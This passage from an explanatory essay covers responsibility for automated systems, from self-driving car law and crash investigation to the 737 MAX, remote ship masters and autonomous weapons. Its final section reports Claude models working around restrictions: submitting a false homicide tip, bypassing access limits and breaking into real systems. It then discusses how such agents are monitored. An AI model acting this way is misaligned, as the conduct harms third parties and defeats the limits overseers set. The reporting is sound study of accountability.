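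The newer rules for automated driving, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, cover many more kinds of system. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, identifies the version for approving vehicles as Regulation 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and lorries. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and run a safety management system. The draft set no minimum time for taking over, so each manufacturer would have to justify its own.

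This is reasonable in principle, because a user needs more time at a busy junction than on an empty road. It also makes the manufacturer show that people can do what the car requires of them. But a motorist who rents an unfamiliar car may not know whether it allows six seconds or twelve. The Department for Transport has asked whether takeover requests should be standard across makes. The FIA similarly wants different countries' rules to give the "fallback user" the same role, and points out that a car's technical ability to drive does not mean an ordinary motorist will know how to operate it.

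### American and Asian approaches

In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies build vehicles, while the states regulate driving and most claims for compensation. In California's vehicle code, the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Florida treats the automated system as the operator while it is on. That relieves the person in the car of responsibility as operator, but a machine cannot pay a fine or explain what it did, so another rule has to give those duties to a company.

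California's definition did not help police much with driverless taxis. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit. The same law requires manufacturers to provide an emergency telephone line and to respond when emergency services order vehicles out of an area. Unlike a passenger, the company's staff can carry out such an order.

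There is less federal law on these roles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the federal road safety regulator began updating its guidance on automated driving in July 2026 and will accept comments for a year, but the guidance is voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed binding duties. The SELF DRIVE Act, which House members introduced in 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case. Another bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require them to define where their systems can operate safely and prevent the systems from operating elsewhere. No such restriction applied to George McGee's Tesla on the road in Key Largo.

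In China, Shenzhen's 2022 rules hold the driver responsible if there is one. If there is not, the vehicle's owner or manager is responsible, but can recover compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. South Korea is considering a more thorough change. *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* ("Who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes?") (Seol, 2026) reports on a seminar at the National Assembly in August 2026. Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the country's road traffic authority, argued that courts should establish what role, authority and duty each person or company had, and whether they fulfilled that duty, instead of asking who was driving. Kim would apply this to manufacturers, operators, safety managers, remote assistants and maintenance firms, and would base criminal responsibility on the breach of a duty instead of on the outcome alone. Kim also proposed a single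 law covering everything from permits to punishment, because the existing duties are scattered across several statutes.

Including authority in the list is important because a remote assistant may have a duty to keep passengers safe but no authority to stop the vehicle. A law that listed only duties would make it easier to find someone to blame after a crash, but would not make the blame fairer.

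### The EU AI Act and the competence of overseers

The EU's AI Act deals more directly than most traffic laws with whether a person can oversee the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These duties correspond fairly closely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of knowledge and causal power, although no law can guarantee an overseer's self-control or intentions.

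Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a car, which the Act leaves to the EU's rules on vehicle approval. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. It has no equivalent instruction to consider the overseer's training and authority, because Article 26, which covers them, is in a different part of the Act. Article 26 would not apply to private motorists in any case, because it excludes personal, non-professional use.

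The AI Act can still affect automated driving indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management, such as software that controls traffic signals. It also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. A taxi company that used AI to score its remote operators' attention might therefore have to assign a competent person to oversee the scoring system, while no comparable duty applied to the operators' oversight of the taxis.

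These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay makes little difference to cars, because vehicle approval rules govern them.

### Defective products from December 2026

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for injury caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The directive expressly counts software as a product, so the supplier of a car's detection program can be liable as well as the carmaker. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December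 2026, while the old rules from 1985 continue to cover earlier ones.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect was likely.

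A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory text gives an inattentive machine operator as an example of foreseeable behaviour, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that its design was safe provided the driver paid attention. If a defect and a third person's carelessness together cause the injury, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount and must seek a contribution from that person. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was 33 per cent. The manufacturer has some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

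### Five seconds after the request

The table shows how these laws would apply to the invented crash if the British Act were fully in force and the car gave the driver ten seconds to take over.

| Law | Who had to drive at five seconds | The user's position | Who compensates the van's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | The system | Immune from driving offences | The car's insurer, which can try to recover the money from the manufacturer |
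| German Road Traffic Act | The system, until the user could take over without undue delay | Still the driver in law, but culpable only if negligent | The keeper, regardless of fault, normally through an insurer |
| UN Regulation 157 | The system | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| California | The system in practice, but the user is the "operator" | No fixed period of immunity | Whoever a court finds negligent or responsible for a defect |

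A supervising driver under Regulation 171 would have been responsible throughout, whether or not the car gave a warning. The EU directive could also allow a claim against the carmaker. The car was required to keep driving safely during the ten seconds, and if hitting the van broke a mandatory safety requirement, a court would presume the car was defective.

The British result changes if the authorisation allows only four seconds. The immunity would then have ended one second before the crash, unless the car did not deal safely with the user's lack of response. Driving into a visible van looks like a failure to do so. Once the user had produced some evidence of that failure, the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The user would therefore probably avoid conviction, but the shorter takeover period would make the trial more complicated and riskier for them.

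Suppose instead that the user grabbed the wheel after four seconds and swerved into a motorcyclist. They would no longer be the user-in-charge. In Britain, their defence would depend on whether a careful and competent driver could have done better in the circumstances. Those circumstances should include the fact that the user was reading four seconds earlier. Drivers need time to steer steadily again after a takeover, so it would be unfair for a court to compare this user with someone who had been driving all along.

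### Arguments over who should carry the burden

Supporters of immunity argue that a law cannot tell people they may look away and then punish them for not looking. A minister told the UK Parliament in December 2025 that legal responsibilities would shift to the self-driving entity while the vehicle drives itself. This is accurate about regulatory duties but could mislead the public about punishment. A human who drove into a stopped van might go to prison for dangerous driving. A company whose software did the same would face only a fine or the loss of its authorisation, unless someone had also hidden safety information. Some victims would probably want someone punished, as Danaher predicted.

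The user had no part in the driving, so that is not a good reason to punish them. But it does support examining whether managers who knowingly release dangerous software should be prosecuted for releasing it, as well as for concealing the danger. The British Act's main offences for companies concern information. A manager who honestly told the regulator about a serious fault, persuaded it to accept the risk and then released the car would not commit them.

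Strict liability helps the van's driver, who needs money for treatment and knows nothing about the car's software. In Britain the insurer will pay first and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer has more expertise than the victim and deals with many similar crashes, so it is better placed to find a pattern of defects. It can also pay an injured user, who would normally have no claim as the driver, though a court may reduce the payment if the user contributed to the crash, for example by not installing an update.

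The Chamber of Commerce argued in the Benavides appeal that heavy liability discourages useful safety features. This argument also applies to strict product liability. It applies less to keeper liability under German law, because insurers can spread the cost among many owners without anyone having to show that the car was defective. But unless insurers recover their money from the manufacturer, it has little reason to improve the car.

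Leaving the driver responsible keeps the law simple. Police know whom to question, and drivers have a reason to put their phones away. This is hard to avoid for partial automation, because the car needs a supervisor and the law should not suggest otherwise. The rule is much less fair when the inquiry stops at the driver's lapse. A court can hold the supervising driver to their duty and still examine whether the carmaker gave them a task that many ordinary drivers would fail. British law gives that driver no immunity, but the marketing offences and ordinary product liability put some of the burden on the carmaker.

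Even a British user-in-charge who claims the immunity will have to show that the system was on at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. After the crash with the van, the user may remember a chime and an impact but not know whether five seconds or eleven passed between them. The car will have recorded the time, but an innocent user could still be convicted if nobody can retrieve that record.

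## Records, explanations and investigations

Even a record that survives may not be precise enough. UN Regulation 157 lets a car's automation log give times in whole seconds, so a recorded gap of four seconds between a takeover request and a crash could be anything from just over three seconds to just under five. If the user had four seconds to take over, the log could not show whether that time had run out before the crash.

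A forum that questions people after a crash must be able to check their answers. It has to find out who or what was driving, what the system detected, what information it gave the human and what the human did. Early accounts can be wrong even about who was driving. When a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing both people in it, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. NTSB (2021) examined the steering wheel and data from the car's crash recorder and found that the driver's seat had been occupied.

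### What cars record

Engineers developed the crash data recorder, or "black box", for ordinary cars. When it detects an impact, it saves a few seconds of data on the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals, but it does not have to record whether the car was steering itself. A separate automation log lists when the system started and stopped driving and when it prompted the user to take over. Neither record shows what was on the road, so investigators also need video and other sensor data. The table gives some of the current rules.

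| Record | Contents | How long it lasts | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash data recorder (US federal rules) | Speed, accelerator, brakes and seat belts for at least 5 seconds before impact, rising to 20 seconds in later models | In the car until someone downloads it; the recorder locks the data if an airbag deploys | The owner or lessee; others generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations |
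| Automation log (UN Regulation 157 and German law) | Switching on and off, takeover requests, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, failures | German law requires deletion after six months, or three years if the car was in a crash | In Germany, the authorities, and anyone who needs it for a claim arising from the crash |
| Sensor data from autonomous vehicles (California) | At least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years after the collision | Usually the company; others need its cooperation or a legal order |

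In the United States, no federal rule requires a partially automated car to keep an automation log, so investigators depend on what the manufacturer chose to record. The EU requires crash data recorders in new cars but forbids them to store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. National authorities can get the data only for crash research and analysis. These limits protect drivers' privacy but leave the data of little use for proving what a particular driver did.

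Remote operation needs to be recorded too. Germany requires keepers of driverless vehicles to store the commands people send from outside the vehicle, the manoeuvres they approve and the network delay. The duty applies to near misses as well as crashes. But a list of commands does not show what the operator could see, so investigators would also need the images from the operator's screen.

### The crash in Katy

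On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, who was delivering food, told first responders the car was on "autopilot". According to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he also said he had passed out.

The driver let investigators download the car's records. KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026) lists airbag control module data, dash-camera and exterior video, and records of steering, braking, acceleration and speed. The car had slowed almost to a stop before he pressed the accelerator. As it approached a left turn, the system signalled and began to steer left. The driver then pressed the accelerator harder, and the wheel turned right instead, according to FOX 26 Houston's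 *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. The pedal was fully down within six seconds. The car reached 73 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, and investigators found no sign of braking in the final minute.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. It also identifies the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, rather than Autopilot. The other records were essential because a crash data recorder that met only the five-second minimum would have missed the start of the six-second press and the turn signal before it.

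The records largely establish that the car went so fast because the driver pressed the accelerator, not because of a decision by the software. Investigators found no stuck pedal, obstructing floor mat or mechanical fault. Why he pressed the pedal remains unknown. He may have meant to speed up, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. Medical tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs, but they would not show whether he had fallen asleep. Footage of his face would help, but KPRC mentions none.

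Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, alleging recklessness. Investigators cite Google searches from May, including "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggest that he wanted the car to drive more assertively. That might explain a light press on the accelerator, but it is a poor explanation for holding the pedal down while heading for a house.

It is also unclear whether the driver or the system was steering. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* argues that "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading. In the Benavides case, pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control but left its steering, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on. If Full Self-Driving works the same way, the driver may have controlled the speed while the system still controlled the steering. A record of how hard the driver was turning the wheel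 could show which of them steered the car to the right.

The pedal data also do not settle the family's lawsuit, which alleges that Tesla's systems were defective and failed to prevent the crash. A court would need to know whether the car detected the end of the road and the house, whether it warned the driver, and whether emergency braking was still available. It would then have to decide whether Tesla should have limited the acceleration. Tesla can reply that drivers need to be able to override the system to escape danger, and that an ordinary car would also have responded to the pedal. But this car had a planned route and had just begun a turn, so there was more reason than in an ordinary car to treat full acceleration in another direction as a possible mistake.

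Tesla published its reading of the data four days after the crash, about three weeks before NTSB's report, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving*. Tesla was right about the pedal, but this meant that a company facing a lawsuit was the first to describe the evidence to the public. After the driver's arrest, the family's lawyers were still planning to obtain the crash data and analyse it themselves. Security cameras in the street provided a useful check because Tesla did not control them. Their footage confirmed the car's path but could not show what was happening inside the car.

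### Explaining a learned system

Investigators may be able to tell from a log that a car did not brake for a van, but not why. In Tempe, they could follow how the software's classifications changed because the software labelled each object before planning a path. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a path or steering commands, and may not produce a label for the van that an engineer could look up.

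The most useful method for an inquiry is probably replay. Engineers run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software, check that it makes the same mistake, then change one thing and run it again. For the taxi that hit a cyclist at sunset, they could remove the faint second image. If the software then braked, and did so with many similar recordings, that would be good evidence that the second image caused the failure. Editing an image can affect the software in unintended ways, so engineers should also try some edits that ought to make no difference. Replay is possible only if the company has kept the raw sensor data and the exact software, which it may have updated several times since the crash.

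Another method produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Such a map might suggest that the network was responding to a shadow instead of the van, but it can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced similar maps, which means those methods cannot reliably show what a network has learned.

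Some driving systems can also describe their decisions in words. These descriptions are easy to understand but may not give the real cause. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave language models example questions in which the first option was always correct. This pushed the models towards the first option on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. The experiment did not involve driving, but it gives courts good reason to treat a system's own explanation as a hypothesis to test by replay.

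Even a successful replay would not show whether anyone at the company was at fault. To determine that, investigators need test results, earlier fault reports and the names of the people who approved the release. The European expert group requires that someone be able to explain a vehicle's behaviour through human choices, and such an explanation depends on these documents at least as much as on access to the network.

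### Investigating without blame

The NTSB investigates crashes to find their probable cause and recommend ways to prevent others. It cannot punish anyone or order a recall. American law bars lawyers from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, although they can use much of the factual evidence its staff collect. People questioned by investigators therefore have less reason to fear that an honest answer will cost them money.

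Companies can take part in an investigation as "parties" because investigators often need their technical help. Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. Party status gives a company early access to the investigation, so the NTSB restricts what parties may publish. In 2018 it removed Tesla from another investigation for releasing information before investigators had checked it. People who represent claimants cannot be parties, so the Avila family's lawyers have no comparable access.

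Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates statutory inspectors with a similar purpose. They will investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles to reduce risk, not to establish blame. They can require information, which should help when a company is reluctant to cooperate. But they cover only vehicles that have passed the self-driving test. A crash like the one in Katy, where a driver was supervising partial automation, would probably be left to the police, although it raises many of the same questions about design.

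Courts and regulators need to be able to assign fault, which can discourage people from cooperating. In the Katy case, the Harris County Sheriff's Office brought the manslaughter charge. The driver's consent gave investigators much of the evidence against him, so a lawyer might well advise the next driver to refuse consent and make the police get a warrant. Marquette University Law School nevertheless welcomes the involvement of criminal law, noting that George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, was fined only $1,000.

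One reasonable compromise is to protect what people tell safety investigators but let courts obtain the machine's records. A car records the pedal position whether or not its driver is candid, so keeping that data from a court would not encourage honesty. The compromise works less well for a company's internal safety reports. Engineers may write these reports less frankly if they expect a jury to read them, but the reports can be the best evidence that managers knew about a danger.

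Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because a court can let each side's experts examine the software without making it public. The public then has to rely on the experts' conclusions, but the injured person gets an independent examination. Protecting privacy requires limits on what investigators collect. They may need a few minutes of cabin video to find out whether a driver was awake, but they usually don't need records of months of journeys.

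### Reporting many crashes

A defect may become apparent only when someone compares many crashes. In the United States, that is mainly the job of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA has selected 46 crashes involving Tesla's driving systems for special investigation in the past decade, including the Katy crash, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A separate NHTSA investigation into crashes in fog and other poor visibility could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas.

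NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated system of Level 2 or above was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the system switched off just before impact, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the Benavides collision. Companies have five days to report a crash after learning that it killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

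Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. These are among the details outside researchers most need to tell a faulty system from a misused one. NHTSA still receives them, so confidentiality limits public scrutiny more than it limits the regulator's work.

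The reports have other weaknesses. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes classified partially automated systems as more highly automated ones, or the reverse, and is working with them to correct this. A company whose cars transmit data will probably learn of more crashes than one that waits for complaints, which can make its cars look more dangerous. The reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version for no longer requiring a report when a crash involving a partially automated car results only in a tow. Such a crash can still reveal a fault, and might have injured someone at a slightly higher speed.

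In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged while it plans a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism", but rejects mandatory reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. This is a fair concern, since a near miss is harder to define than a collision and a large fleet could have thousands. However, a company does not have to report a case in which a supervising driver brakes just in time for a stopped van that the system ignored, even though the system failed in the same way as it would in a fatal crash.

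## Pilots, ships' masters, military commanders and supervisors of AI agents

Aviation collects reports of the kind of near misses that carmakers don't have to report. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report hazards and their own mistakes. Airline pilots hold specialised licences, and their employers usually test them in a simulator every six to twelve months. They are much better prepared than motorists to take over from automation, but whether it is fair to expect more of them depends on what the manufacturer has told them, as the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show.

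### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air, so a wrong reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

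This happened to Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

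The Lion Air pilots had several minutes, years of training and every reason to save the aircraft. They also had causal power, because two cockpit switches could cut off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had agreed to this. Pilots had already learned a drill for a tail motor that runs by itself, and Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. MCAS moved the tail in bursts, whereas the drill was for continuous movement. The pilots also had to make sense of a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings at the same time, a combination that Boeing had not tested, according to the NTSB.

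Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. A third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit, and the crew eventually used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. The task was possible, but one success with an extra pilot is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two should have managed it. The crew's entry in the maintenance log described faulty instruments but left out the shaking column and the switches, so the next pilots did not learn what had saved the aircraft. Even in a just culture, pilots cannot report that MCAS malfunctioned if they have never heard of it.

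After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the drill and then told them about MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that Ethiopian investigators should have examined the crew's performance more closely, since the pilots had left the engines near take-off power. Some criticism seems fair, but the pilots had read about the fault without practising it in a simulator. Instructors could not have offered this training before Boeing told airlines about MCAS. The FAA required such practice before it let the 737 MAX carry passengers again, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

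The pilots of Air France 447 at least knew that their autopilot had disconnected. The Lion Air pilots were trying to counteract software that their manual did not mention, so blaming them for failing to diagnose it would be scapegoating.

Accountability at Boeing was patchy. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decide how much training pilots need, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Only one of them, Mark Forkner, stood trial. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed. A jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the prosecutors' request.

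### Masters who command from the shore

A ship's master has traditionally been on board, with authority over everything that happens there. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships that allows the master to work in an office on land (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, 2026). Under the code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment.

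This tells investigators whom to question first, which is often unclear with a driverless car. It also addresses the danger of confusion when control is transferred. In 2017, near Singapore, sailors on the American destroyer USS John S. McCain unintentionally moved steering control from one console to another and thought the steering had failed. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The NTSB criticised the navy for insufficient training and poor bridge procedures. The new code does not cover warships, but two remote centres could make the same mistake when one hands a cargo ship to the other. The code therefore calls for clear procedures and enough time for the new master to understand the situation before accepting responsibility.

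Masters usually have more time than drivers. A ship travelling at 14 knots takes about eight and a half minutes to cover two nautical miles, so a master who learns of a stationary fishing boat at that distance can check the radar, consult a colleague and still turn. But large ships need much of that time to change course, and a master busy with another vessel would have less of it. Each ship has one master, but a master may be responsible for more than one ship. A remote centre may also operate several ships, though IMO suggests that regulators may need to review their approval when a centre that runs one ship takes on a second. IMO's suggestion resembles the European expert group's demand that companies match technology to the human capacity available.

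The code makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with relying on a satellite link that can fail. Suppose a ship loses contact with the shore and stops, as its designers intended, but drifts into a ferry's path. The master owes investigators an explanation but could not control the ship as it drifted. If the designers chose a poor response to lost contact, they are better candidates for blame than the master. The master is harder to excuse if they approved a route through an area where they knew the link was unreliable, because the software should not use a voyage plan without the master's approval.

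Remote operators should at least meet the international qualification standards for seafarers and have extra training in remote work. They should also help to test the systems in realistic situations before regulators certify them. Such testing is closer to the experiments that Langer and colleagues recommend than to a checklist. One questionable provision lets authorities count remote work as time at sea when operators renew their certificates. A master could then stay certified for years without handling a ship from its own bridge, and might lose skills needed in an emergency on board.

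Ships should log enough detail for investigators to reconstruct both remote commands and automated decisions, which is more than most cars record. But the minimum storage period is only 30 days, so if a fishing crew reported a near miss six weeks later, the evidence could be gone.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Governments will meanwhile collect data from ships that use the voluntary version. It is too early to tell whether remote masters can carry out the duties the code sets out for them.

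### Commanders and what they can foresee

Under the law of war, a commander who orders an attack must aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To meet these duties, the commander has to foresee the effects of the attack. An officer who fires a shell knows roughly where and when it will land, but one who launches a weapon that selects its own targets has to predict what will enter the area and how the software will classify it.

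Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road and attack armoured vehicles. A farmer later drives a tractor onto the road, and the drone mistakes it for an armoured vehicle and kills the farmer. If the commander had seen test results showing this error, or knew that farmers used the road at that time of day, there would be a strong case for blaming the commander. If neither is true, a conviction for a war crime is unlikely, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. The commander's state is still responsible in international law for what its forces do, and may owe compensation even though nobody is culpable. Sparrow expected this absence of a culpable person to be typical of autonomous weapons.

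Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. That rule is little help here because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The commander's own earlier decisions matter more. Limiting the patrol to ten minutes and a short stretch of road would have made it much easier to predict who might be there. Such limits on a weapon are roughly equivalent to a car's operational design domain.

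Putting a person in charge of firing does not solve the problem if that person relies on the machine's classification. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had to decide quickly, and their training had encouraged them to trust the system. They could have stopped the launch, but they had little opportunity to discover that the classification was wrong.

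The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can understand. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. This flexibility makes sense, because a ship's defences against missiles may have to fire faster than anyone can approve. But the word "appropriate" leaves the armed forces to decide how much judgement is enough, much as "sufficient" leaves a similar decision to carmakers.

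The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed firmer limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The ban would directly address the commander's inability to foresee those effects. In November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

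States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without settling whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and more than 70 supported this a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count for the broader question of whether there should be binding rules at all. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for such rules, so it has an interest in a high number, but the support is clearly wide.

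The convention works by consensus, and its review conference in Geneva ended on 20 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. For now, a commander's duties come from existing law and from national policies, which each state can change on its own.

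### Supervisors of AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as browsing websites or filling in forms, with little human input. Its supervisor may be the person who set the task, an engineer who runs thousands of agents at once, or a customer who asked one to book a flight. None of these supervisors needs a licence, and an agent can take many actions before any of them checks what it has done.

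Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can go wrong. The company reported four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a browsing tool

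Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and says that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that OpenAI had, the month before, disclosed six cases in which its own models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways.

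The best-documented of Anthropic's cases began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that contact to 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

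*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out, and most of the delay occurred because it hadn't noticed the tip. The police were still angry, and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. The harm was small partly by luck, since a more convincing tip might have passed the spam filter and sent detectives after an innocent person.

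The police could not have prevented this, because they did not know that anyone was testing an agent on their site. The people who designed the task could have prevented it by using saved copies of web pages, blocking the agent from submitting forms, or excluding government sites. They probably could not have predicted a false murder tip, but they could have predicted that an agent working on random pages would sooner or later find a form that it should not send. Their position is similar to that of a manager who runs a taxi fleet knowing that its cars will eventually hit somebody, except that the precautions here would have cost much less.

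Managers also had power, because they decided whether evaluations could use the live internet. In October Anthropic switched off that access for all its internal evaluations. It could presumably have done so in July, though its tests would have been somewhat less realistic. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic added that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clearer instructions cannot be the only safeguard.

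On this evidence, Anthropic as an organisation met the conditions of power and foresight better than any one employee. Whether a particular employee was culpable depends on whether they knew that the agent could submit real forms and whether they could have stopped it. Blaming whoever was on duty that day would be unfair if their job did not include watching the agent's individual actions.

People cannot watch everything that AI agents do. After four serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts left out some relevant ones and so missed one of the four incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan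 flagged. If people had spent one minute on each flagged transcript, the work would have taken about 153,000 hours, or 85 years for one full-time employee. Supervisors of agents therefore depend on other software to select what they review, and they can miss problems that it fails to flag.

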